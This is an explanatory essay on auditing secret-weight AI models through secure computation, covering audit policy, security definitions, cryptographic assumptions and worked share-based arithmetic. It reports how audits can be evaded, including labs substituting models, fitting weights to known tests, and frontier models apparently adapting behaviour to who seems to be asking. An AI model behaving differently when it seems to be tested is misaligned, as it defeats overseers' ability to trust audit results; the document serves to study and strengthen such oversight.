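# Verifying a Proprietary AI Model by Secure Computation When the Developer May Cheat

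## What an auditor must establish without seeing the weights

An external audit of an AI model is a test by someone other than the company that built it. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with its architecture, determine what it outputs. If the weights are public, an auditor can easily run the test on its own machine. But the developers of most leading commercial models (the labs, from here on) keep the weights secret, so an auditor has to learn how such a model behaves from a company that holds the only copies and has a stake in the result. Cryptographers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1980s under the name of secure computation. They design protocols that let parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. How much can such a protocol establish about a model if the lab may cheat?

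On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline is part of an accord that the six companies signed in September. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

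The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party for an annual audit. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California and Virginia have started work on rules for auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes a California registry that anyone offering AI audits must join, and a Virginia study of licensing.

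None of this requires testing a model's behaviour while its weights stay hidden. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a stage before the signed one, protects secrecy by restricting what the auditor may do. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", but the company may forbid copying and note-taking and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. How auditors should scrutinise the model itself is unsettled, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

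### One lab, one auditor, one score

Let a lab hold weights w. An auditor holds test questions x = (x₁, …, xₜ) and the right answers l = (l₁, …, lₜ). Both know the architecture M, the recipe by which the weights turn a question into an answer, M(w, xᵢ). Both want a single number to come out, the score:

score = (z₁ + … + zₜ) / t, where zᵢ is 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ and 0 otherwise.

With 1,000 questions and 870 right answers, the score is 0.87. At the end, the lab should have learned nothing about x and l except this score, and the auditor should have learned nothing else about w. The notation is close to that of *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for running private tests. In a safety test, the questions might be requests for help with a weapon, and the right answer a refusal. The two sides then have to agree on a written rule for what counts as a refusal,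 as they do on M.

Sharing M is already a concession, because many labs guard their architectures. Rajore and colleagues state that cryptographic systems of this kind assume all participants know the architecture. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including architectural ones, halve the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. A lab that has found such an improvement may not want to show it to anyone.

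In a real version of this example, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026, *Double Blind Evals*) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on private questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate without either side seeing the other's secret. They used a sealed processor, so both sides had to trust its manufacturer.

The lab hides the weights w because anyone who copies the file has the model. Bucknall and colleagues say that training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, and they also cite national security and misuse as reasons to guard the weights. The lab also keeps by-products of the model's operation secret, because an outsider can use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words to infer facts about its internal dimensions. Trask and colleagues know of no lab that has given frontier weights to an outside evaluator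 so that the evaluator could keep a test secret.

The auditor hides x and l because a lab can train on questions it has seen. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of small language models on text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems. Scores on MATH rose with the number of copies, steeply at around 100, and the larger models gained more from the same number. These models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than the models an auditor would worry about, but the trend suggests that larger models could gain even more.

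An auditor can leak test data to a developer without anyone intending it. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of published evaluations that found 42% of the papers may have exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simply by using the models. An auditor who tests through the lab's online interface sends every question to the lab in plain text. The lab can promise to keep no logs, but the auditor cannot check this. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous if they reach people who would misuse them.

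*LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that hiding the questions makes it harder to interpret why a score changed. A lab that fails a secret test cannot easily show that the test was bad.

If the lab and the auditor both trusted a third person, they could give that person w, x and l to run the test and announce the score. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) observe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that such a person is hard to find and that the cost often makes the arrangement impractical. Secure computation aims to remove the need for this person, and cryptographers judge a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary world in which the trusted person exists.

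### Four claims behind a passed test

Suppose the score of 0.87 is a pass. An auditor who then writes that the lab's model behaves acceptably is relying on four claims:

1. The score is correct. It is the true share of right answers from whatever weights the lab entered.
2. The score belongs to the right model. The weights the lab entered are the ones the audit is about.
3. The tested answers represent the model's behaviour on other inputs.
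4. The tested model is the one the lab deploys.

A lab that runs the test itself can report a score of 0.95 when its model scored 0.87. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) considers researchers who prove a benchmark score on private weights. Such a proof rules out a false score, but it shows the public only that the researchers have some set of weights that reaches the score. They could have trained those weights just for the test.

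A developer commits input substitution when it enters a different model from the one the audit concerns. The second claim is then false even if every calculation is correct. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version of a model that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best, so a lab can gain by showing auditors one version and customers another. Trask and colleagues cite a milder case, in which a lab tried 27 private variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published the top scorer. To rule out substitution, the auditor needs at least a way to specify which model is being audited. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works, but something must still tie that identifier to particular weights.

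A model that passes a test can still fail on other inputs, even if the developer never substitutes another model. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) prove this in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*. For any task with infinitely many possible inputs and at least two possible answers, and any finite set S of test questions, there is a model that answers every question in S correctly and every other question wrongly. This model gets a perfect test score, but if inputs in real use fall inside S with probability μ(S), its error rate in real use is 1 − μ(S), which is close to 1 when the test covers only a small fraction of what users ask.

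The lab has to know S to build such a model on purpose, which is another reason to hide the questions. Carmakers knew how their emissions would be tested. Volkswagen designed diesel engines to run cleaner under test conditions than on most roads, and Buchsbaum and colleagues mention reports that a Fiat diesel switched off its emission controls after 22 minutes of driving, when the German test lasted 20. But hiding the questions may not be enough, because a model can react to signs of who is asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. Frontier models adapted their behaviour, though the effects were small on average, and they tended to answer apparent employees of AI labs more cautiously.

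The claim about deployment concerns what the lab does after the test, since it could enter the weights it named and later serve customers a different model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* therefore proposes a check during use, in which the customer compares a fingerprint of the weights behind an answer with the fingerprint from the evaluation. Even with this check, a deployed product contains more than w. For example, the lab chooses how to sample answers and may add filters around the model.

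An auditor may have good reason to test a model that nobody will deploy. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators who want the upper limit of a dangerous capability ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Input substitution matters just as much here, since a lab could hand over a weaker model. Because the tested version is not the one on sale, the auditor also needs to know how the two are related.

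### Secret sharing, commitment and zero-knowledge proof

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only in combination. Suppose the lab's secret number is 37 and it does arithmetic on a clock with 100 positions, where 0 follows 99. The lab picks a random number, 81, gives it to the auditor and keeps 56. The pieces add up to 137, which is 37 on this clock. The auditor's piece was picked at random, so it carries no information about the secret.

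The two sides can also calculate with the pieces. Suppose the auditor splits the number 25 in the same way, keeping 60 and giving the lab 65. Each side adds the two pieces it holds. The auditor gets 141, which is 41 on the clock, and the lab gets 121, which is 21. These add up to 62, the sum of 37 and 25. Neither side has shown its number to the other, though in this toy case each can find the other's by subtracting its own from the sum. The agreed output always reveals whatever follows from it. Multiplication takes more work, but a model's calculation comes down to operations of this sort, so two parties can run a model on questions even when neither holds both the model and the questions.

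A commitment is a cryptographic way to hide a value and prevent its owner from changing it later. Two people can use one to play rock-paper-scissors over the telephone. The first player chooses "rock", adds a long random string, and feeds the result to a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. She reads the fingerprint aloud, and the second player says "paper". She then reveals her word and the random string, and he recomputes the fingerprint to check them. She cannot switch to "scissors", because she cannot find a string that would produce the same fingerprint with that word. He could not have worked out her choice beforehand by hashing the three possible words, because he did not have the string. A lab can commit to w in the same way and publish the fingerprint. This prevents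 the lab from substituting other weights later, but it does not prove that the committed weights are the ones the auditor cares about.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a hidden value is true and reveals nothing else about the value. In the standard example, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The prover can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of being right in twenty consecutive rounds is less than one in a million. A proof is called sound if a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted. The verifier never learns which ball is which colour, because the prover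 only tells him whether he swapped them, which he already knew. Buchsbaum and colleagues mention that a country could use such a proof to show that an object is a real nuclear warhead without disclosing its design.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues combine the last two tools. In their protocol, the lab publishes commitments to its weights and training data, computes whatever function the auditor asks for, and releases the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the result correctly from the committed values. If that function is the score, the auditor gets a number tied to one particular w. But Bucknall and colleagues object that the lab, which does the computing, can see the whole audit, so the auditor could not keep x and l secret.

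## What it means for a protocol to be as good as a trusted party

In what cryptographers call the ideal world, the lab and the auditor both trust a person who runs the test, tells the auditor the score and forgets everything else. A real protocol replaces this person with messages between the lab's computer and the auditor's. It counts as secure if anything an attacker can achieve in it, they could also achieve in the ideal world.

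Cryptographers define a protocol's security by comparing it with an ideal world, rather than by requiring that nobody learn anything. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on the proof technique behind these definitions, uses encryption to show why the comparison is needed. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message may correctly announce that the message is in English. If he knew that beforehand, he didn't learn it from the encrypted message. He should therefore be compared with another eavesdropper who intercepts nothing. If she can work out as much as he can, the encrypted message revealed nothing. The comparison with an ideal world also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of forbidden outcomes might miss.

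### The audit as a function

An ideal functionality is an exact description of the trusted party: what it receives, what it computes and what it hands to whom. For the audit it is

f(w, (x, l)) = (λ, s)

The lab enters w and the auditor enters (x, l). The pair on the right lists their outputs. The lab gets the empty string λ, meaning it receives nothing, and the auditor gets the score s. The auditor can tell the lab the score afterwards. The architecture M, the number of questions t and the lengths of the inputs are public. Lindell's definitions assume that both parties know the input lengths, so they don't require a protocol to hide how many weights the lab's model has.

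Every later guarantee is relative to f. If f output the model's full answers to the auditor instead of a score, even a perfectly secure protocol would reveal those answers.

### When both sides follow the rules

The weaker of the two standard definitions deals with semi-honest parties. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. Everything it has to go on is its view, which consists of its own input, the random numbers it drew, and the messages it received:

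view = (input, r; m₁, …, mₖ)

A simulator is an algorithm for faking this view from only the party's input and output, which are all the party would have had in the ideal world. If the fakes are indistinguishable from real views, anyone who can extract a fact about the weights from a real view could also extract it from a fake one, which the simulator made without access to the weights. The messages therefore reveal nothing about the weights beyond what the party's input and output already reveal.

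The toy addition of 37 and 25 on a clock with 100 positions shows how a simulator works. It ended with the auditor holding 41 and the lab holding 21. Suppose the lab now sends its 21 to the auditor, who adds it to 41 and gets 62. The auditor has then received two messages, the lab's random piece, 81, and the 21.

The simulator for the auditor is given the input 25 and the output 62, but not the lab's 37. It splits 25 at random as the auditor would, say keeping 60 and giving away 65 as before. It then draws a random number, say 14, as the lab's first message. The auditor's sum would then be 14 + 60 = 74, so the simulator sets the other message to 88, because 74 + 88 = 162, which is 62 on the clock. In a real run, the first message is also equally likely to be any of the hundred numbers, and the last is whatever number makes the total equal the output, so nobody can tell (14, 88) from a real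 pair. The lab's view is easier to simulate, because the lab receives a single random number and no output.

In this example the fakes follow exactly the same distribution as the real views. Most protocols achieve a little less. Two distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm D that looks at a sample and answers 1 or 0 behaves almost the same way on both:

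|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ μ(n)

Here n is the security parameter, which works like the length of a key, and "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of n. The gap μ(n) must be negligible, meaning that for every constant c, it falls below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. Even if D is given w, x and l, it must not be able to distinguish a real view from a fake one.

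A protocol securely computes f against semi-honest parties if there are efficient simulators S_lab and S_aud such that, for all inputs,

S_lab(w) ≈ view_lab(w, (x, l))

S_aud((x, l), s) ≈ view_aud(w, (x, l))

where ≈ stands for computational indistinguishability, and if the auditor's output equals s except with negligible probability. This last condition is correctness, and it has to be there separately. Imagine a protocol in which the two sides exchange no messages and the auditor always writes down 0.5. It leaks nothing and both simulators have an easy job, but it is not an audit.

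Privacy and correctness can be stated separately only when f is deterministic. Lindell gives the example of two parties who pool their lists and should each receive an independent random sample from the pool. A faulty protocol gives both the same sample. Each view looks normal by itself, but each party knows what the other received. The general definition therefore compares the view together with both parties' outputs, and the faulty protocol fails this test.

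### When one side may cheat

A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. It can replace its input with another, choose its "random" numbers, send nonsense or stop. The simulators above then no longer work, because they start from the party's original input and the corresponding output. If the lab does not use w, nobody can determine the correct output without knowing what it used instead. A malicious party may also want to distort the result, and a definition that covers only what the party learns would not rule this out.

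The malicious definition compares whole attacks. For every efficient attacker in the real protocol, there must be an efficient attacker in the ideal world who has the same effect. That makes it important to know what an attacker can do in the ideal world. Suppose the attacker controls the lab. The ideal execution then goes like this:

1. The lab holds w and the auditor holds (x, l). The attacker may also hold some extra information z, for instance questions that leaked before the audit.
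2. The auditor sends (x, l) to the trusted party. The attacker sends w, or other weights w′ of the same length, or a message that it is aborting.
3. If the attacker aborts here, the trusted party tells the auditor and the run is over.
4. Otherwise the trusted party computes f on whatever it received and gives the attacker its output first. For the lab, this output is empty.
5. The attacker tells the trusted party to continue or to abort. If it continues, the auditor receives the score of w′. If it aborts, the auditor receives a notice of the abort.
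6. The auditor reports what it received. The attacker reports anything it can efficiently compute from w, z and its own output.

An attacker that controls the auditor may enter any questions x′ and "right answers" l′, and it sees the score before choosing whether to continue or abort.

Write ideal(f, S) for the pair of results at the end of this execution, the honest party's output and the attacker's output, where S is the attacker. Write real(π, A) for the same pair after a real run of the protocol π with attacker A. Then π securely computes f with abort if

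for every A there is an S such that ideal(f, S) ≈ real(π, A)

for all inputs and every z, whichever party the attacker controls.

S is again called a simulator, but it has more to do than before. It typically runs A inside itself and plays the honest party's role with invented messages. According to Lindell, S must make the messages look real, find out which input A is effectively using so that it can send that input to the trusted party, and make the messages fit the output that comes back. To find the input, S can often rewind A, which means returning it to an earlier state and trying a different message to see how it responds. A real auditor could not extract the lab's weights this way, because it cannot return the lab's computers to an earlier state.

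The ideal world lets the attacker abort because no protocol can prevent this in general. When two parties exchange messages, one of them usually learns the result first and can then refuse to send the last message. Lindell notes that guaranteed delivery of the output is impossible in general without an honest majority, which two parties cannot have if one cheats. The definition therefore requires only that the real attacker gain nothing more than an ideal attacker who can also abort.

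The definition covers a single run of the protocol, but an audit may involve many. A composition theorem shows that a protocol meeting the definition stays secure over many runs, provided each one finishes before the next begins. A lab that serves several auditors at the same time needs a protocol that meets a stronger definition, known as universal composability.

### Why the honest party's output is part of the comparison

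Suppose a protocol ends with the lab and the auditor each holding a piece of the number of right answers. The lab is supposed to send its piece to the auditor, who adds the two to get the true number, 870. If a cheating lab adds 80 to its piece before sending it, the auditor gets 950 and reports a score of 0.95.

The lab has learned nothing about the questions, so comparing only what attackers learn would not reveal this protocol's flaw, which appears in the auditor's output. In the ideal world, the auditor receives 0.95 only if the lab enters weights that answer 950 questions correctly, and the lab must enter them without seeing the questions. Unless the lab has weights that good, an algorithm D that looks at the auditor's output can easily tell the two worlds apart, so the protocol is insecure under the malicious definition. The definition assures the auditor that the score is honest only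 because the pair includes the auditor's output.

In the ideal world, the lab has to hand over specific weights before the run has told it anything about x, and the score is correct or incorrect relative to those weights. Lindell explains why it does not work to drop the ideal world and call a score correct whenever some weights exist that would have produced it. That definition would be almost useless in an audit, because nearly any score can be reached by some weights, such as those of a model that has memorised the answers. The lab may have no feasible way to find these weights, or it may be able to find them only after seeing the questions. Because the ideal world requires the lab to choose its weights first, a secure protocol also prevents one party from fitting its input to the other's. Lindell's example is a sealed-bid auction, in which a bidder should not be able to bid exactly one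 dollar more than a rival whose bid is still secret.

### What even the ideal world allows

The trusted party scores whatever weights it receives, so input substitution does not count as an attack under the malicious definition. Of the four claims behind a passed test, a protocol that meets the definition establishes only that the score is correct for the weights the lab entered. To establish more, the auditor has to change f so that it also checks the weights against something, such as a commitment. If the extra information z includes leaked test questions, the lab can prepare weights for them, and even a perfect protocol will report the inflated score.

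The output can also reveal secrets, as the sum did in the toy addition. *Oblivious Transfer and Secure Computation* (Reddy and Yurek, 2019) discusses a similar function, XOR, which returns 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A protocol in which the two parties simply tell each other their bits is secure for XOR, because the ideal world would have revealed just as much. A cryptographically secure protocol therefore doesn't necessarily keep the inputs secret, and a lab has to decide for itself whether it can accept what f reveals.

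A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so the auditor learns at most log₂ 1,001 bits, or just under ten, about the weights from each run. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, so copying it exactly from scores alone would take on the order of a billion runs.

But a malicious auditor can choose its inputs so that those ten bits reveal as much as possible of what the lab wanted to keep secret. It enters one question once, a second twice, a third four times and so on up to a ninth question 256 times, which takes up 511 places. It fills the other 489 with questions whose "right answers" no model could give, so they always count as wrong. The number of right answers then shows exactly which of the nine questions the model got right. A count of 5, for example, means it got the first and third right, because 5 = 1 + 4. An auditor who had promised to report only an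 average has learned nine facts about the model, and can learn more with more runs. The lab can ask for a different f, in which the trusted party refuses repeated questions or returns only "pass" or "fail", and a pass-or-fail result gives away one bit a run.

The ideal world also lets the lab stop early, and how much this helps the lab depends on who gets the output. Since f gives the lab no output, the lab must decide whether to abort without knowing the score. If f sent the score to both sides, a cheating lab could see a disappointing score of 0.62 and stop before the auditor received it. The lab also cannot abort only when the auditor asks about a weak spot, because in the ideal world it never sees the questions. It can still stop for reasons it already had, such as knowing that its model is bad. The auditor then knows that the lab stopped the run, but the definition gives the auditor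 no evidence to convince a regulator that the lab, rather than the auditor, stopped it. The two sides should agree beforehand on what an unfinished test means.

### A protocol that is secure against cheats but not against honest parties

*A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) shows that a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not always secure against semi-honest ones, even though a malicious party can do everything a semi-honest party can and more. In its example, a sender holds a bit a and a receiver holds a bit b. The receiver should learn a OR b, which is 1 unless both bits are 0, and the sender should learn nothing. In the protocol, the sender sends a, and the receiver works out a OR b.

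The protocol is insecure under the semi-honest definition. If b = 1, the result is 1 whatever a is, so in the ideal world the receiver learns nothing about a. In the protocol, the receiver sees a. A simulator given only b = 1 and the output 1 would have to produce the message a, which it can only guess.

The protocol is secure under the malicious definition. Suppose the attacker controls the receiver. The simulator is an attacker in the ideal world, so it may enter any bit, and it enters 0 instead of 1. The trusted party returns a OR 0, which is a, and the simulator passes this on as the sender's message. This matches the real message exactly. If the attacker controls the sender and sends some bit a′, the simulator enters a′, and the receiver's output is a′ OR b in both worlds. A homework problem in the University of Illinois' *CS 507, Topics in Cryptography* (2025) has the same structure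 with AND in place of OR, and there the simulator enters 1.

The anomaly arises because the malicious definition makes the attacker stronger in both worlds, and a stronger ideal attacker can reproduce more of what happens in the real protocol. Hazay and Lindell call it a technicality and repair it by letting a semi-honest party change its input as well. With that change, security against malicious parties implies security against semi-honest ones.

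A protocol that is secure against malicious parties protects the lab's weights as well as a trusted party who will run any test the auditor enters, but not necessarily as well as one who runs only the test the auditor announced. When the lab works out what it might give away, it should therefore consider the most revealing tests the auditor could enter.

In other respects the malicious definition is far more demanding. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, it requires a protocol to withstand every program that runs in polynomial time, while the semi-honest definition requires it to withstand only one known program, the protocol's own instructions.

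### The problems that have to stay hard

The secrecy of the toy addition depends only on randomness, so it holds however much computing power anyone has. Multiplication is different, and a model's calculation involves a lot of it.

Two parties can multiply secret bits using oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two bits and a receiver chooses one to receive. The sender doesn't learn which bit the receiver chose, and the receiver doesn't learn the other bit. Suppose the lab holds a secret bit a, the auditor holds a secret bit b, and each wants a random-looking piece of the product ab. They add modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The lab picks a random bit r, keeps it as its piece, and offers r and r + a. The auditor takes r if b is 0 and r + a if b is 1, so either way it holds r + ab. The two pieces add up to ab because r + r = 0. Reddy and Yurek use essentially this step to build protocols for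 any calculation that a circuit can perform.

The oblivious transfer itself needs a problem that is hard to solve. Lindell's tutorial works through a protocol that uses a trapdoor permutation, a function that anyone can compute forwards but only the holder of a secret, the trapdoor, can compute backwards:

1. The sender picks such a function and sends it to the receiver without the trapdoor.
2. The receiver prepares two values. It makes the one that matches its choice by picking a number and computing the function forwards. It draws the other value directly, so it does not know which number lies behind it.
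3. The sender uses the trapdoor to work both values back to their numbers. From each number it derives a mask, a bit that is hard to predict without knowing the number. It covers each of its two secret bits with one mask and sends both.
4. The receiver knows one of the numbers, so it can remove one mask.

The simulator for the receiver knows the bit that the receiver chose but not the other one, so it puts a 0 under the other mask. If the hidden bit is 0, the simulated view is identical to a real one. If the hidden bit is 1, an algorithm that could tell the two views apart could also predict the mask, and so partly invert the function. The proof that nobody can tell the views apart therefore assumes that nobody can partly invert the function in this way. Someone who learns to invert it can read both of the lab's offers, r and r + a, and subtract one from the other to get a.

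Protocols for private inference, in which one party runs its model on another party's secret question, rely on several such problems. Beimel, Malkin and Micali list the difficulty of factoring large numbers as sufficient for oblivious transfer. *Security against Malicious Adversaries* (Lindell, 2015) discusses a version that depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which means finding the exponent k for which gᵏ = h, given g and h. Modern software usually uses the elliptic-curve version of this problem, which allows shorter keys. Many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs use pairings, an additional operation that some elliptic curves allow. Commitments and several faster protocols also need secure hash functions or ciphers.

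Homomorphic encryption, which allows one party to calculate on data that stays encrypted, mostly depends on a problem called learning with errors. Someone picks a list of secret numbers and publishes many sums of them, such as 3s₁ + 7s₂ + …, each off by a small random amount. School algebra would recover the secret if the sums were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with the errors. This is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To save time and space, designers choose the coefficients according to a pattern, which gives the "ring" and "module" versions of the problem. The size of the pattern is the ring's degree n.

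Researchers have recently found weaknesses in some of these foundations. On 30 November 2026, a panel of cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main finding is a quantum algorithm that solves some ring and module versions of learning with errors in about n^(log n) time, up to constants in the exponent. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than the exponential time that designers had counted on. The panel calculates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the new US standards for encryption and signatures, but it expects the attack to improve. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the special pattern, and some of its results strengthen the case for them. The panel also mentions separate attacks on patterned lattices that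 run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards are safe for now because they use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, and the attack has an advantage only at extremely large degrees. This applies only partly to private inference, because homomorphic encryption typically uses degrees of several thousand or more, and its designers raise the degree to get more security. The encryption standard instead keeps the degree, n, at 256 and adds more components, and CIRG points out that the attack's advantage appears as n grows. Private inference is therefore closer to the range where the attack has an advantage, but this alone does not make the attack practical, and it would still need a large quantum computer.

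In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect the new US standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

Outsiders have tried to guess the rest from an advisory that the US National Security Agency issued on 2 December. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Much of today's software would use those curves for oblivious transfer. The agency's list of algorithms to look out for also includes pairings, but Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that being listed does not prove an algorithm is weak, because the agency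 usually approves only one algorithm of each kind.

This changes which protocols an auditor can safely assume meet the definitions, but not the definitions themselves or the parts of a protocol that rely on randomness alone, such as secret sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the six companies that have promised to hire auditors. If an audit of either one relied on an affected algorithm, the lab would know of a weakness that the auditor did not. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. That is sensible for everyone else's security, but the auditor has to guess which algorithms are affected. Until it knows more, it would do best to avoid 256-bit curves and pairings.

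The secrets also need protection for longer than the score does. If nobody could cheat during the test, a later discovery does not make the score wrong, but the secrets must stay protected for as long as they are valuable. Each side can store its own view indefinitely, and the other side cannot check that it was deleted. Someone who later breaks the oblivious transfer may be able to recover parts of the weights from an auditor's old records, or from a stolen copy of them. In protocols where the auditor sends its questions to the lab under homomorphic encryption, the lab holds the encrypted questions and may one day be able to read them. Valsorda quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

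Designers can replace a weak part without redesigning the whole protocol. The composition theorem that covers repeated runs also lets them prove a large protocol secure on the assumption that a trusted party performs the oblivious transfers. They can then substitute any secure oblivious transfer, including one based on lattices. CIRG recommends building systems with replaceable parts and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A replacement protects only future runs, so before its first audit, a lab that expects its weights to be valuable for ten years has to choose cryptography it expects to last that long.

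## The case for assuming that both sides follow the protocol

Most software that can run a language model without exposing its weights meets only the semi-honest definition. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, while hiding the model, the input or both. Forty-nine of them protect both the model and the input, as an audit requires. The review classes 55 of the 62 as semi-honest and four as secure against malicious parties, and finds the other three unclear. An auditor who assumes that both sides follow the protocol therefore has far more systems to choose from.

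### Adding and multiplying with shares

A neural network alternates between linear and non-linear steps. In a linear step, it multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the products. In a non-linear step, it changes each sum in a way that multiplication and addition alone cannot. A common non-linear step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

To run the network on secret shares, the lab splits every weight into two random-looking pieces and gives one to the auditor. The auditor turns its questions into numbers and splits them the same way. The two sides then work through the network together. After each step, each side holds one piece of the result, so neither sees an intermediate value. They compare the model's answers with the correct ones in the same way and combine only the pieces of the final score.

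Additions need no messages, as in the earlier toy example, but multiplications do. If w = w₁ + w₂ and x = x₁ + x₂, the product wx includes w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, and neither side holds both factors of these terms. The usual solution is a multiplication triple, also called a Beaver triple: two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, which neither side knows and both hold in pieces. Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, describe how it works. The two sides reveal w − a and x − b to each other and then use

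wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

Suppose the weight is 7, the question is 5, and they calculate on a clock with 101 positions. The triple is a = 3, b = 8, c = 24. Then w − a = 4 and x − b = −3, and the formula gives 24 + 32 − 9 − 12 = 35. Neither side can do this sum alone, because each holds only pieces:

| Number | Lab's piece | Auditor's piece | Total on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
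| w | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| x | 17 | 89 | 5 |
| a | 20 | 84 | 3 |
| b | 55 | 54 | 8 |
| c | 70 | 55 | 24 |

For w − a, the lab calculates 60 − 20 = 40 and the auditor calculates 48 − 84 = −36, which is 65 on the clock. They exchange these numbers and add them to get 105, or 4 on the clock. For x − b, they exchange 63 and 35, which add up to 98, or −3. Each side then puts its own pieces of a, b and c into the formula, and only the lab adds the last term, −12. The lab gets 70 + 220 − 60 − 12 = 218, which is 16 on the clock. The auditor gets 55 + 216 − 252 = 19. The pieces 16 and 19 add up to 35.

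In a real network, a and b are tables of random numbers, so the two sides can multiply a table of weights by a table of inputs in a single exchange of messages. Real weights also have decimals, so *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) multiplies every number by 2¹² and rounds it, which turns 1.5 into 6,144. After each multiplication, the two sides have to remove the extra factor of 2¹². Some earlier systems let each side do this to its own piece. That takes almost no work, but *Sigma* cites research showing that it is insecure, and uses a method that takes more work.

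The two sides can prepare the triples themselves, for example with oblivious transfer, or use a dealer, a third party that hands out the pieces beforehand and then takes no further part. Gupta and colleagues use a dealer. This brings back a trusted party, but its job is much smaller because it never sees the weights or the questions. Still, if the dealer tells the auditor that a was 3, the auditor can add the public 4 and learn that the weight is 7.

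The two sides also need a new triple for each multiplication. If they used a = 3 again to hide a weight of 9, the auditor would see 4 and then 6, and would know that the two weights differ by 2.

### Simulating one multiplication

To show that the multiplication reveals nothing, we need a simulator that can fake what each side sees. The lab starts with the pieces 60 and 17, receives 20, 55 and 70 from the triple and 65 and 35 from the auditor, and ends with 16. In the ideal world, it would have only 60, 17 and 16.

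The simulator randomly draws the lab's pieces of a and b, say 33 and 10, and the two public differences, say 50 and 2. The lab's own parts of these differences are 60 − 33 = 27 and 17 − 10 = 7, so the auditor's messages must be 23 and 96. Finally, the simulator chooses 57 as the lab's piece of c, because that value makes the lab's result 16.

These fakes have exactly the same distribution as real views. In a real run, the lab doesn't know the auditor's piece of a, which is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers. So w − a is also equally likely to be any of them, whatever w is, and the same goes for x − b. The simulator for the auditor works the same way. To cover a whole network, *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds one simulator for each component and chains them together. It then replaces the real messages with simulated ones, one component at a time, and shows that nobody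 can notice any of the replacements.

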